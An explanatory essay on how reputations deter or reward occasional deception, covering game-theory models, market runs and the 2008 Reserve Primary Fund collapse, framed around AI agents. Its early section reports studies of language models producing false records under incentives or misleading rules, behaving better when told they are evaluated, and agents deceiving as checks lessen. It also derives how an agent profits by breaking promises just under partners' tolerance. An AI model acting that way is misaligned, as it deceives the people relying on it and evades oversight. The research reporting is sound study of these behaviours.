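An agent may keep 300 small promises and then break the first large one. In *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations*, Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser (2010) point out that most public records count complaints without showing how much was at stake. Their example is an eBay seller who describes goods honestly except for the occasional very expensive item. At the time, buyers could look up 90 days of past sale prices, so such a seller had to take a break after cheating.

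A partner who judges large orders only by other large orders has few cases to judge from. If only 5 of an agent's 300 kept promises were for more than $10,000, those 5 are compatible with a breach rate of up to 45 per cent on large orders.

A partner who judges agents by their number of breaches may even misjudge which one is more likely to cheat. In the model Aperjis and colleagues study, all agents are equally honest and only their temptations vary, so an agent with more recorded breaches is less likely to cheat next time because it is closer to losing all its business.

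It isn't clear that today's AI agents breach mainly when the stakes are high. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven open-weight models to fill in records such as tax reports and medical claims from given facts. Adding a sentence that tied the outcome to the interests of the model's role or client reduced the average share of false or incomplete records from 36.7 to 32.5 per cent. But a sentence stating a preference for a favourable result raised the share more often than it lowered it. These stakes existed only in the prompt, so the result may not apply to an agent that handles real money.

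Giving the models an excuse had a much larger effect than changing the stakes. In a related test, the researchers replaced the normal filing rule with an internal one that produced a false record if the model followed it. One such rule required the model to give journalists the number of albums distributed as if it were the number sold. The average share of bad records rose from 1.2 to 24.8 per cent. All seven models got worse in the album case, while many didn't change in the other four. Even a long history without breaches is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will respond to an unfamiliar instruction.

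Being watched can change behaviour too. When Qi and colleagues told the models that they were being evaluated, the average share of bad records fell from 32.4 to 25.4 per cent, though most of the individual decreases varied from one run to the next. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, Jung and colleagues told models either that future partners would see their choice or that it was anonymous. The reasoning models cooperated 11.6 points more often when the choice was public, and the instruction-following models 3.9 points more. In private, the reasoning models sometimes exploited partners with the highest score more often than those with the second-highest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model studied represents tests and real use differently somewhere internally. A model may therefore have the information it needs to act differently when tested, though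 this finding alone doesn't show that it does.

A good record can also lead a partner to check less, so that fewer breaches are found. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests customer-service agents with a simulated customer that checks their claims less often as its trust grows. The 3/n rule applies only to promises that somebody has checked. A buyer that has accepted 300 inspection reports but checked only 30, and found all 30 correct, can rule out false-report rates above 10 per cent, not above 1 per cent.

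### Lies that no single result can expose

Checking the outcome doesn't always reveal a lie. If an agent says a shipment has a two-in-three chance of arriving on time and it arrives late, the forecast may still have been honest. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2021) tested whether reputation discourages such lies, using 162 participants in Lyon, most of them students.

Half the participants played project managers and half played investors. In each round, a manager privately saw three cards, each with a 50 per cent chance of showing a star, and told the investor how many stars there were. The manager could lie. The investor then either kept 100 tokens or invested them, and the computer showed both players one of the three cards. An investor who had invested got 300 tokens if that card showed a star and 30 if it was blank. The manager got 230 tokens if the investor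 invested and 30 otherwise, whatever the card showed.

A manager who announces three stars and has none is certain to be caught, because every card is blank. A manager who announces two stars and has none can't be caught in that round, because an honest two-star hand also contains a blank. In some sessions, managers met a randomly chosen investor each round. In others, they kept the same investor for all 27 rounds and so had a reputation to protect. The table shows how often managers who lied at least once told each lie when they had the chance.

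| Lie | Chance of exposure | Changing investors | Same investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces three stars, has none | 100 per cent | 27.9 per cent | 1.4 per cent |
| Announces three, has one | 67 per cent | 30.7 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| Announces three, has two | 33 per cent | 41.5 per cent | 16.7 per cent |
| Announces two with fewer, or one with none | 0 per cent | 52.1 per cent | 46.7 per cent |

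Reputation nearly eliminated the riskiest lies, but the difference in deniable lies could easily be due to chance. Among managers who lied, the share who told only deniable lies, and were truthful when they had three stars, rose from 8.6 to 47.4 per cent. With a fixed investor, these managers earned 203 tokens per round, compared with 172 for the other liars.

The shift happened because investors punished proven lies rather than losses. In fixed pairs, they invested in only 16 per cent of rounds that followed a proven lie, but in 63 per cent of those that followed a blank card but no proven lie. Refusing to invest cost them tokens, because investing in every round would have returned 165 tokens on average even if the announcements meant nothing.

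Reputation reduced untrue announcements from 50.4 to 30.5 per cent of the total, but investors earned about the same with it (154.5 tokens) as without it (152.3). If managers had always told the truth, investors would have earned about 10 tokens more with reputation and about 14 more without it. Even with the lying, investors in both cases earned more than those in a version without announcements, who earned 137.4. In an earlier version of the study, Tergiman and Villeval (2019) also made managers compete for each investor's money, and this did not reduce lying.

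The experiment shows how far a clean record can mislead. In the fixed pairs, 97 per cent of managers lied at some point, and about two-thirds of those liars finished all 27 rounds without being caught. An investor who applied the 3/n rule to such a record would have put the manager's rate of lying below about 11 per cent, but the average rate in these pairs was almost three times that. The experiment may understate how careful liars become when lying is illegal, and its investors lost less from lies than they would have if investing had been a bad bet on average.

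Investors could have found some of these liars by looking for patterns. An honest manager announces zero or one star half the time, but managers in fixed pairs did so in only 28 per cent of rounds. An investor who initially thought a manager was equally likely to be honest or to follow this pattern would need about 30 announcements, on average, to be 95 per cent sure which was true. The game ended after 27. Tergiman and Villeval also found little sign that investors withheld money from managers whose announcements were suspiciously good.

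## Does reputation prevent occasional deception or make it pay?

A partner that can't see an agent's intentions has to react to the breach itself. If it leaves after every breach, it will lose honest agents that broke a commitment by accident, but never leaving encourages cheating.

Suppose an agent deals with the same partner round after round. The agent earns 1 in each round and could earn 5 more by breaking its promise on purpose. When it means to keep its promise, it still fails 2 per cent of the time, and the partner can't tell these accidents from deliberate breaches. After each breach, the partner ends the relationship with probability p and otherwise carries on as before.

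Let e be the accident rate, t the temptation and δ the discount factor. To an agent that never cheats on purpose, the relationship is worth

V = 1 + δ(1 − ep)V.

It earns 1 now, and the relationship survives to the next round unless there is an accident that the partner doesn't forgive. Cheating raises the chance that the relationship ends from ep to p, which costs the agent δp(1 − e)V. It doesn't pay if that cost is at least t, which means

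p ≥ t(1 − δ) / [δ(1 − e − te)].

With a discount factor of 0.95, this comes to 0.25/0.836, or about 30 per cent. The partner can forgive the other 70 per cent or so of breaches without giving the agent a reason to cheat, as long as the agent can't predict which ones. The table shows the share of breaches after which the partner must leave, with the same temptation of 5.

| Discount factor | 2 per cent accidents | 10 per cent accidents |
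|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 0.95 | 30 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 0.90 | 63 per cent | even 100 per cent is too little |
| 0.85 | even 100 per cent is too little | even 100 per cent is too little |

At a discount factor of 0.95, leaving after every breach would also stop the agent from cheating, but accidental breaches would then end the average relationship after 50 rounds instead of about 170. A partner that doesn't want to decide at random can instead suspend the agent for seven rounds after each breach. The agent loses 30 per cent of the relationship's value by missing seven rounds, so the threat is as strong as that of leaving at random.

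If the suspension deters the agent from cheating, every breach the partner punishes is an accident, and the partner knows this. *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1982) finds the same thing in cartels. Each firm sees the market price but not how much its rivals produce, so a low price may mean that a rival cheated or that demand was weak. The firms respond to any very low price by competing normally for a while. Since this deters cheating, only weak demand sets off these price wars. The firms still go through with them because cheating would be profitable if low prices went unpunished.

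Punishing accidents lowers an agent's income, and patience doesn't reduce the loss. When the partner leaves just often enough to deter cheating, the agent's average income per round is 1 − te/(1 − e), which doesn't depend on the discount factor. A more patient agent needs to be punished less often but loses more each time. At an accident rate of 2 per cent, the agent loses about a tenth of its income, and at 10 per cent it loses more than half. At a discount factor of 0.95 and an accident rate above about 12 per cent, no threat is strong enough to keep it honest. Reducing an agent's accidents therefore also makes the agent easier to deter from cheating.

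### How imitation builds a reputation

In this game, the partner knows that the agent will cheat whenever it would gain by doing so. Real partners are less certain, because a developer may have built the agent to pay every invoice, however tempting it is not to. Even a small chance of this helps an agent that was built differently.

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, consider a patient player, here the agent, that faces a long line of partners. Each partner plays once, knows the record and does what is best for itself in that round. Suppose the partners break even when the agent breaches 10 per cent of the time, and initially believe there is a 1 per cent chance that it always keeps its promises. The agent has no rule that it must always keep its promises, but it acts as if it did.

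A partner that declines must think the agent is less than 90 per cent likely to keep its promise. If the agent keeps it anyway, then by Bayes' theorem the partners' confidence that it has the rule grows by a factor of at least 1/0.9, because an agent with the rule was certain to keep the promise, which they had thought less than 90 per cent likely. Confidence can't exceed 100 per cent, so partners can decline at most 43 times before they all start relying on the agent.

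Those 43 rounds matter less the more patient the agent is. If it earns nothing in them, an agent with a discount factor of 0.999 still secures at least 96 per cent of what it would earn if it could bind itself to keep every promise. At 0.99, it can be sure of only 65 per cent. Levine and Fudenberg prove that the guaranteed payoff approaches the full commitment payoff as the discount factor approaches 1. The guarantee holds in every equilibrium because the agent can always imitate one that keeps every promise, and will do something else only if it expects to earn at least as much.

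The argument holds only if partners can see what the agent does even when they decline, as they would if both sides chose at the same moment. A supplier that refuses to ship never finds out whether the shop would have paid. Levine and Fudenberg note that the result needs modifying for games like this, where different strategies can look the same to other players. An agent running the shop may never receive a first order, and so never get the chance to show that it would pay.

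Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, extend the result to partners who see only noisy signs of the agent's conduct. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, give an example in which an agent that could bind itself to cooperate would earn 2 per round. Partners see a good sign 90 per cent of the time when the agent cooperates and 10 per cent when it doesn't. If they know the agent is self-interested, it can earn at most 1.875, because they sometimes have to punish it for bad signs that appear even though it cooperated. If they think it might be bound to cooperate, a patient agent earns nearly 2 in every equilibrium.

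The agent can earn even more, nearly 2.5, if partners think it might be bound to cooperate only slightly more than half the time. That is just often enough for them to trust it.

### Breaking just under one promise in ten

The same is true of the shop and its supplier. If the shop always pays, it earns $2,000 per order and the supplier earns $1,000. If the supplier knows that the shop breaks 9 per cent of its promises at random, it still ships, because it loses money only when the rate is above 10 per cent. The shop then earns an average of $2,900 per order and the supplier $100. Each extra percentage point of breaches moves another $100 per order from the supplier to the shop. Above 10 per cent, the supplier stops shipping and both earn nothing.

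An agent therefore profits most from a reputation for breaking promises slightly less often than the break-even rate. The supplier is right about how often promises are broken on average, but doesn't know which ones will be.

Fudenberg and Levine's theorem covers what the agent can earn but not how it behaves. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) works out the behaviour of a sender much like the inspection agent described earlier, which sells items on commission, 30 per cent of them good. Buyers think the agent may be following a fixed rule, such as vouching for 20 per cent of bad items. The agent's reputation is how likely they think it is to be following that rule. After each round, everybody learns whether the item was good.

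In the equilibrium that is best for the agent, its behaviour depends on which of three regions its reputation falls in:

- At the very top, it vouches for every bad item, and buyers still believe it.
- In the middle, it lies some of the time, and buyers strictly prefer to follow its advice. A lie lowers its reputation and the truth raises it, by just enough to leave the agent indifferent between the two.
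- At the bottom, it lies as often as buyers will accept. The drop in reputation is now too small a punishment for a lie, so buyers have to treat the agent worse than its reputation alone would justify.

As the agent becomes more patient, the middle region grows to cover almost every reputation, and the lying rate there approaches μ₀/(1 − μ₀), where μ₀ is the share of good items. If 30 per cent of items are good, the limit is 3 in 7, or about 43 per cent, the same as for an agent that can bind itself to a test. The limit doesn't depend on the rule that the agent imitates, so the patient agent lies about 43 per cent of bad items even if buyers think it may be an agent that lies about only 5 per cent of them.

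The agent lies more often than the rule it imitates allows, so buyers gradually learn the truth. How long its reputation lasts depends on the rule. By the formula Mathevet and colleagues derive for very patient agents, an agent imitating the 5 per cent rule sells about 43 items in 100, and one imitating a 20 per cent rule sells about 51. An honest agent sells 30, and one that can bind itself sells 60.

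An agent with limited patience can do worse by imitating a rule very close to the 43 per cent limit than by imitating one further below it. Buyers can hardly tell a rule near the limit from the agent's own behaviour, so telling the truth improves the agent's reputation very slowly. For any fixed discount factor, a rule close enough to the limit earns the agent little more than honesty would, unless its reputation is already very high. In calculations with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, the agent did better imitating a 20 per cent rule than a 30 per cent one at every reputation up to 0.85.

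Some of these results depend on assumptions that Mathevet and colleagues checked by computation. They assume that a better reputation always raises the agent's best payoff, which held in every case they computed. For the results on very patient agents, they also assume that the lying rate rises with reputation, which held in all but one of those cases. The results describe the best equilibrium for the agent, so buyers who coordinate on a different one could do better.

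### When every agent is tempted

Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, avoids the strange assumption that an agent might be built to break exactly 9 per cent of its promises at random. In his model, every seller would gain by cheating, and buyers are unsure only of how much. Each buyer plays once, moves first and sees how every past deal ended.

Suppose cheating is worth $12,000 to every shop. An honest deal is worth $2,000 to most shops, but suppliers think it may be worth $4,000 to a few and less than $2,000 to a few others. If a $2,000 shop could bind itself, it would break just under 10 per cent of its promises and earn about $3,000 per order. Under Pei's formula, a very patient $2,000 shop can earn at most $2,500 without binding itself, compared with at most $2,000 if suppliers knew exactly how tempted it was.

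The formula depends on the least tempted shop that suppliers think possible, not on how likely they think such a shop is. If suppliers thought some shops might lose almost nothing by paying, the $2,000 shop could earn close to the full $3,000.

Pei also shows how often the shop cheats in any equilibrium that earns it about this much. Over the shop's life, with later orders discounted, suppliers ship and are paid for 75 per cent of orders, ship and are not paid for about 8 per cent, and refuse the remaining 17 per cent. The shop breaks a tenth of the promises that suppliers rely on, which is exactly the rate at which suppliers break even: averaged over all orders placed, they gain $750 from the paid ones and lose $750 on the unpaid ones. These frequencies hold for every type of shop except the most and least tempted.

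In an equilibrium where every type of shop does well, the shop's behaviour has to change with its record. It can't cheat at random at a steady 10 per cent. It would do that willingly only if it were indifferent between paying and cheating every time, and then any shop slightly more tempted would always cheat and suppliers would soon stop shipping to it. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, the shop lowers its reputation by cheating and rebuilds it by paying.

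The agent would be well regarded while breaking about as many promises as its partners will tolerate. This outcome is poor for the partners but the best case for the agent. Pei's model also allows equilibria in which nobody ever ships.

### A reputation for keeping one's word

A shop that expects a bad month could also say so instead of promising to pay. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) study agents known for doing whatever they announce. In their main example, a firm privately learns each day whether good work will be cheap or expensive. It then announces what it will do, and the customer decides whether to trust it. Customers can see whether the firm kept its word in the past, and they think it may be an honest type that always does.

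If good work is cheap on 70 per cent of days, the firm would like to do good work on those days and turn customers away on the rest, which would earn it an average of 0.7 per day. If it couldn't make announcements and had to build a reputation for always doing good work, it might earn only 0.4, because it would also have to do good work on the expensive days. Announcements let a firm decline work without breaking a promise, so it has less to gain from deception.

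But they don't guarantee the 0.7. Customers may decide that only a liar would promise good work. An honest firm then avoids promising it, which confirms their suspicion, and the firm earns nothing.

A little uncertainty about what the firm can do removes this trap. Suppose that on 1 per cent of days the firm can do only good work, perhaps because an inspector is visiting, and on another 1 per cent it can do only bad work. An honest firm must then sometimes promise good work, so making that promise doesn't prove that a firm is dishonest. Each time the firm keeps a promise that customers distrusted, they become more confident that it is honest, so they can distrust promises it keeps only a limited number of times. A very patient firm then earns at least 0.67 per day in every equilibrium.

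The guarantee also holds despite some honest failures. Fudenberg and colleagues let the firm make its announcement before it knows what it can do, as an AI agent might promise a delivery without knowing that a tool will fail. The firm can still secure nearly the full payoff if failures are rare enough and it occasionally makes each kind of announcement by mistake. In this version, an honest firm's reputation may sometimes fall on average, but only when customers expect even a dishonest firm to keep its word, so they still trust the honest firm.

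A dishonest firm earns at least as much as an honest firm would, but it may do so by breaking some promises. Fudenberg and colleagues also don't consider reputations for keeping one's word only most of the time, the kind that makes occasional deception profitable.

### What unrecorded lies are worth

In most of these models, partners reason correctly from the record, but online buyers often look only at a score. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026) ask how often a seller of refurbished phones should lie when its score includes only the lies that somebody detects.

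Let p_h be the share of phones that are good, γ the probability that a lie is detected and recorded, and u the lying rate, meaning the share of bad phones that the seller describes as good. The score tracks how honest the seller has been about bad phones. It rises when the seller admits that a phone is bad and falls when somebody detects a lie. Undetected lies don't affect it. If the seller lies at a steady rate, the score settles around

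r = (1 − u) / (1 − u + γu).

A seller that lies about half of its bad phones and is caught in 30 per cent of those lies has a score of 0.77. Buyers who take the score at face value think it lies about only 23 per cent of its bad phones.

How many buyers accept a recommendation depends on the score and on their tolerance, M, which is the gain from buying a good phone divided by the loss from buying a bad one, each compared with not buying. When M is 1 for the typical buyer, the lying rate that sells the most phones is

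u* = √p_h / (√p_h + √γ).

If both p_h and γ are 0.3, u* is 50 per cent. The seller then recommends 65 phones in 100, and 65 per cent of buyers accept, so it sells about 42, compared with 30 for an honest seller. Only 46 per cent of the recommended phones are good, although the score implies 65 per cent. The typical buyer needs at least 50 per cent of them to be good, so it loses money on average without knowing it.

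| Chance of detecting a lie | Best lying rate | Score | Sales per 100 phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 71 per cent | 0.89 | 64 |
| 10 per cent | 63 per cent | 0.85 | 55 |
| 30 per cent | 50 per cent | 0.77 | 42 |
| 80 per cent | 38 per cent | 0.67 | 32 |

In this table, the sellers that lie most have the highest scores, because they face worse detection, which hides more lies than they add. Comparing scores between marketplaces can therefore badly mislead buyers if one marketplace checks less than the other.

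The seller gains from lying only because buyers take the score at face value. If buyers knew the detection rate and corrected the score for undetected lies, the seller in this example could not sell more than 30 phones in 100 at any lying rate. When M is below 1, the seller does best against such buyers by never lying.

Buyers who don't make this correction can still keep a seller honest if they are cautious enough. The seller does best by never lying if M is no greater than γ. The supplier in the earlier example stands to lose nine times what it could gain, which corresponds to an M of 0.11. If typical buyers in this model were equally cautious, detecting one lie in nine would be enough to keep the seller honest.

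A seller might also build up its score honestly for a while and then exploit it with a run of lies. Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that when the score moves slowly, this does no better than holding the score steady at the best level. In their simulations, cycles did do better when demand was seasonal, as did wide swings when switching between honesty and lying carried a fixed cost.

### Why reputations run out

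Even a well-managed reputation may not last. Cripps and colleagues prove that if partners see only noisy signs of an agent's conduct, they will eventually learn that the agent isn't bound to the behaviour it has been imitating, unless it would have chosen that behaviour anyway in a single round.

This is because one more bad sign does little harm to an agent with a very good reputation. In the earlier example, where a reliable agent breaks 1 per cent of its promises and a bad one breaks 30 per cent, a single breach cuts a partner's confidence from 90 to 23 per cent. If the partner starts out 99.9 per cent confident, the same breach only cuts it to 97 per cent. The agent can therefore break an occasional promise without losing much trust, but over time these breaches reveal what kind of agent it is. If it never broke a promise, partners would learn nothing from signs of a breach and would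 ignore them, so the agent would have no reason to keep its promises.

This is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's result, which guarantees a patient agent nearly the full commitment payoff. Fudenberg and Levine fix the partners' initial beliefs and consider ever more patient agents, for which the early years of good reputation can last long enough to make up almost the entire payoff. Cripps and colleagues fix the agent's patience and consider what happens in the long run. A reputation can therefore be worth building even though a partner that arrives late may be dealing with an agent that has already lost it.

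Perfect monitoring can protect a reputation for keeping every promise, because one breach exposes the agent at once. But a single breach is consistent with a reputation for keeping 91 per cent of promises, so the agent can gradually come to break more than 9 per cent, just as it could if partners saw only noisy signs of its behaviour. A reputation that lets the agent profit from occasional breaches is therefore less durable than one for keeping every promise.

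An agent that loses its reputation may still keep some trust. Partners who know that it is self-interested can still deter it by threatening to leave after some breaches, as in the game at the start of this section. But they may also stop cooperating for good. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if something keeps partners unsure what the agent is like, such as the possibility that its character changes over time.

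### Patience, a lasting identity and a public record

These results hold only if the agent cares about the distant future. If the agent in the first game has a 10 per cent chance each round of being shut down for unrelated reasons, its effective discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.855, and the partner must end the relationship after 96 per cent of breaches instead of 30 per cent. The agent also has to keep the same identity throughout, because otherwise losing its reputation would be no punishment.

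Most models assume that each partner deals with the agent only once. A partner that expects to return may refuse a good offer now to influence what it gets later, which the basic imitation argument doesn't allow for. Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues (1996) study partners that look ahead but are less patient than the agent. In *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) find that reputations the agent can't observe also disappear.

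For reputation to deter cheating, news of a breach must also reach enough future partners. The record need not be detailed, since in the main model of Fudenberg and colleagues, customers see only whether the firm kept its word each time. In the first game, all the agent's future business is worth at most 19 to it today. If only a fifth of future partners hear about a breach, the agent risks less than 4 to gain 5. It will then cheat even if everyone who hears about the breach refuses to deal with it again.

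## Why has trust in lenders and funds collapsed after small losses?

A loan is a promise to pay, so credit markets have a long record of how people react when promises fail. In some markets, lenders carry on even though borrowers fail to repay about a twentieth of what they owe every year, but in others, investors tried to withdraw most of the money within days of a loss of about 1 per cent. Economists have three main explanations for such collapses, and in all of them people can leave in large numbers while nearly every promise is still good.

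### When good sellers leave first

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) is about buyers who can't tell a good used car from a bad one. Suppose a hundred owners offer used cars for sale. A good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, and its owner won't sell for less than $9,500. A bad car is worth nothing. Since buyers can't tell them apart, they offer the average value of the cars for sale.

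If buyers think 4 per cent of the machines are bad, they will pay up to $9,600, and the owners of good machines will sell. If buyers think 6 per cent are bad, they will pay at most $9,400, so the owners of good machines keep them. Only bad machines are then left for sale, and the market closes. The limit is 5 per cent because buyer and seller together gain 5 per cent of a good machine's value by trading it.

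In the break-even formula, the price is fixed and the buyer decides whether the risk is worth taking. Here the price falls to cover the risk, and the lower price drives honest sellers away. Higher interest can drive away a lender's careful borrowers in the same way.

The market can also shrink in stages. Suppose five machines are worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000 to their owners, and each is worth 20 per cent more to a buyer. The sellers have no way to prove that their machines are good, so buyers offer $3,600, the average machine's value to them, and the owners of the best two refuse to sell. The other three are worth $2,400 to a buyer on average, so the owner of the $3,000 machine refuses too. The next offer is $1,800, which the owner of the $2,000 machine refuses, and only the worst machine is sold. All five sales would have benefited both sides, but four of them fail even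 though nobody lies or breaks a promise.

### Leaving because others may leave

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) explains how a sound bank can fail. Suppose 100 people each put $100 into a fund that promises to return the money on demand. The fund lends out the $10,000. The loans will bring in $11,000 next year, but they would sell today for only $8,000.

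If 10 people leave today, the fund has to sell an eighth of its loans to pay them. The remaining loans will bring in $9,625, or about $107 for each of the 90 who stay, which is more than the $100 they would get by leaving. But if 27 people leave, those who stay will get less than $100 each, so they would do better to leave too. If everyone tries to leave, the fund can pay only the first 80 people, and the last 20 get nothing even though no borrower has missed a payment.

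So everybody stays or rushes to leave depending on what they expect the others to do. A small loss on the loans makes a rush easier to start. The table is based on the assumption that the loss reduces next year's income and today's sale price by the same percentage.

| Loss on the fund's loans | Number of people leaving that makes it better for the rest to leave |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| 2 per cent | 21 |
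| 5 per cent | 13 |
| 8 per cent | 4 |

Even after losing 8 per cent, the fund could pay everyone $101 next year if they all waited. The loss matters mostly because each person knows that the others have heard about it too.

The shop's suppliers could start a run of this kind. A supplier that ships on 30-day terms needs the shop to have goods to sell in the meantime, and those goods come from other suppliers. If it hears that the shop's agent missed a payment to somebody else, it may demand cash simply because it expects the other suppliers to do so.

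### Debt that nobody inspects

Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton and Bengt Holmström's *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* offers a third explanation. Some debt is so safe that checking it would waste money. People trade it unchecked, and it is useful as a substitute for cash because nobody has to worry that the other side knows more about it.

Suppose a company treasurer lends $100,000 overnight at 4 per cent a year, with bonds as security, and earns about $11. Examining the bonds properly would cost $500. As long as the treasurer thinks the chance of losing the money is one in a million, examining them would save at most 10 cents on average, so it isn't worth doing.

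Then a bank reports losses on similar bonds, and the treasurer decides that the chance of losing everything may be one in a thousand. The expected loss is now $100, against $11 of interest. Examining the bonds would cost about 45 nights' interest, so the treasurer puts the money somewhere else without checking them, even though they may be good. The borrower could offer a much higher rate, but that might look like a sign of trouble.

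Gorton has compared the panic of 2007 to a food scare. If a small amount of contaminated beef is on sale and nobody knows where, shoppers stop buying beef altogether, because eating something else for a while is easier than finding out which beef is bad.

A partner that relies on an agent without checking its work is in a similar position. Where the risks are lowest, the breach rate the partner can tolerate depends on the cost of checking, because if it suddenly has to check every promise, dealing with the agent may no longer be worthwhile.

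### The Reserve Primary Fund

A money market fund takes cash from companies and households and lends it for short periods to banks, businesses and governments. Investors expect to be able to redeem each share for $1 on any day. No law guaranteed this in 2008, but *The Cross Section of Money Market Fund Risks and Financial Crises* (McCabe, 2010) notes that only one small fund had lost investors' money between 1983 and September 2008. When a fund's loans went bad, its sponsor, the company that ran it, usually covered the loss to protect its reputation.

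The Reserve Primary Fund had invested cautiously for decades, but in the summer of 2007 it began buying riskier debt, including some issued by the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Its yield rose above its competitors', and its assets more than tripled in the year to August 2008.

When Lehman announced its bankruptcy on 14 September 2008, the Reserve Primary Fund had assets of $62.5 billion, including Lehman debt with a face value of $785 million, according to Judge Paul Gardephe in the later fraud case, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Reserve Management Company, Inc. et al*. The Lehman debt was 1.26 per cent of the fund's assets. ThinkAdvisor's *Reserve Funds Charged with Fraud* (2009) reports a figure of 1.2 per cent from a complaint by the Massachusetts regulator.

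A fund could round its share price up to $1 as long as a share was worth at least 99.5 cents, so the Reserve fund could keep its price at $1 only if the Lehman debt was worth at least about 60 per cent of its face value. On Monday morning, its trustees valued the debt at 80 per cent, which made the loss 0.25 per cent of the fund, small enough to round away. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US funds, later alleged that the managers had market data indicating a value of no more than 30 to 40 per cent. At that value, the loss would have been between 0.75 and 0.88 per cent, and the fund would already have broken its promise of $1.

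Without waiting to find out, investors asked for about $40 billion in two days, nearly two-thirds of the fund. The bank that handled the fund's payments stopped paying investors soon after ten on Monday morning, when about $10 billion had gone out. On Tuesday afternoon, the fund valued its Lehman debt at zero and announced a share price of 97 cents.

If all investors had shared the loss equally, a share would have been worth about 98.7 cents. Most of the further drop probably came from the run. If investors withdrew $40 billion at the full $1 a share, the whole $785 million loss would fall on the remaining $22.5 billion, and a share would be worth 96.5 cents. McCabe describes this as the general weakness of a rounded price, because anyone who gets $1 for a share worth less passes the difference on to those who stay.

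The fund closed, and a court ordered its assets divided equally among the remaining shares. Investors eventually got back more than 98 cents on the dollar, according to the SEC, but some had to wait more than a year for cash they had expected to withdraw the same day.

The managers may also have made a promise they didn't intend to keep. The SEC said they told investors and rating agencies on the Monday that the company would support the $1 price, although it hadn't decided to do so. The SEC also cited internal emails indicating that these assurances slowed withdrawals. In 2012, a jury found that the management company had violated civil fraud laws but cleared its chairman (Los Angeles Times, *SEC wins partial victory in case against money-market fund*, 2012). It also cleared his son, the fund's president, of defrauding investors, but found him negligent on one claim (Treasury & Risk, 2012).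 If the assurances did slow the run, they helped the investors who were already leaving at the expense of those who believed them.

### How the run spread

Other funds had made the same promise, and investors began to doubt them too. Over four weeks, investors withdrew $450 billion from prime funds, which lend mainly to banks and companies. That was 21 per cent of the funds' assets. Funds that held only government debt took in large sums over the same period, although their investors could also withdraw at $1 a share on any day. The right to withdraw was therefore not enough to cause a run unless investors also had some doubt about what the fund owned.

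The investors who watched most closely left fastest. McCabe finds that prime funds for institutions such as companies and pension funds lost 30 per cent of their assets, while those for ordinary savers lost 5 per cent. Institutions can lose more by staying, and those that subscribed to a data service could see how much money had left each fund the day before. *Runs on Money Market Mutual Funds* (Schmidt, Timmermann and Wermers, 2016) finds that daily withdrawals fit a model in which investors try to guess what others will do. Their *Online Appendix to "Runs on Money Market Mutual Funds"* shows mathematically why inattentive investors make a fund safer. An investor who hears bad news and knows that many others haven't heard it expects fewer of them to leave, so has less reason to leave first.

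Investors used the breach at one fund to judge others, but they did so with some care. Of the 116 institutional prime funds that McCabe studied, 10 lost more than half their assets, but 20 gained money. Withdrawals were larger at funds that had paid higher yields, which suggests riskier loans, and at funds whose sponsors looked less able to cover a loss. The run slowed only after 19 September, when the US Treasury offered to guarantee the funds.

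### Losses that investors never saw

The Reserve fund's loss was not unusual. Cipriani, Holscher and colleagues (2013), in *Twenty‑Eight Money Market Funds That Could Have Broken the Buck*, used confidential reports to regulators to work out what fund shares were really worth that autumn. At least 29 funds fell below 99.5 cents at some point, five of them before Lehman failed. Their average loss was 2.2 per cent, and one fund lost almost 10 per cent. Sponsors made up the difference at 28 of the 29 funds, so investors got their dollar and hardly anybody knew about the losses.

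An earlier crisis supports the same conclusion. In August 2007, the market for a type of short-term company debt broke down, partly because some of it depended on risky mortgages. More than half of institutional prime funds held debt that led a sponsor to support at least one fund, whereas only 12 per cent held Lehman debt a year later. Sponsors supported at least 44 funds, and no fund paid investors less than $1 a share. Prime funds' assets fell by 0.8 per cent in three weeks, then grew by 24 per cent over the following year.

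So the share of funds with bad loans was much higher in the 2007 crisis, which caused almost no withdrawals. Investors reacted to how often funds broke promises to them, and that rate stayed at zero in 2007 because somebody else covered the losses. An operator that compensates partners whenever its agent fails could likewise keep their trust at a failure rate that would otherwise drive them away.

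Investors who had seen sponsors cover every loss put still more money into prime funds, including the Reserve fund, whose sponsor turned out to be unable to pay. Cipriani and colleagues warn that doubt about whether a sponsor will step in can itself set off a run. A promise that depends on a voluntary rescue looks equally safe whether or not the rescuer has the money, until the rescue is needed.

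The two crises also differed in that in September 2008 banks had stopped lending to one another, and nobody knew which firms the government would save after it had let Lehman fail. The Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade association, blames the withdrawals on this freeze and the uncertainty about policy. It has an interest in that explanation, but investors' move into government funds, rather than out of money funds altogether, supports part of it.

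### Microfinance in Andhra Pradesh

Microfinance companies make small loans without collateral, mostly to poor women in villages. Borrowers in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh used to repay more than 95 per cent of what they owed, but they repaid between 10 and 15 per cent in 2011 and less than 1 per cent in 2012 (Ballem, 2018, *Access to Credit in Andhra Pradesh Post the Microfinance Crisis*).

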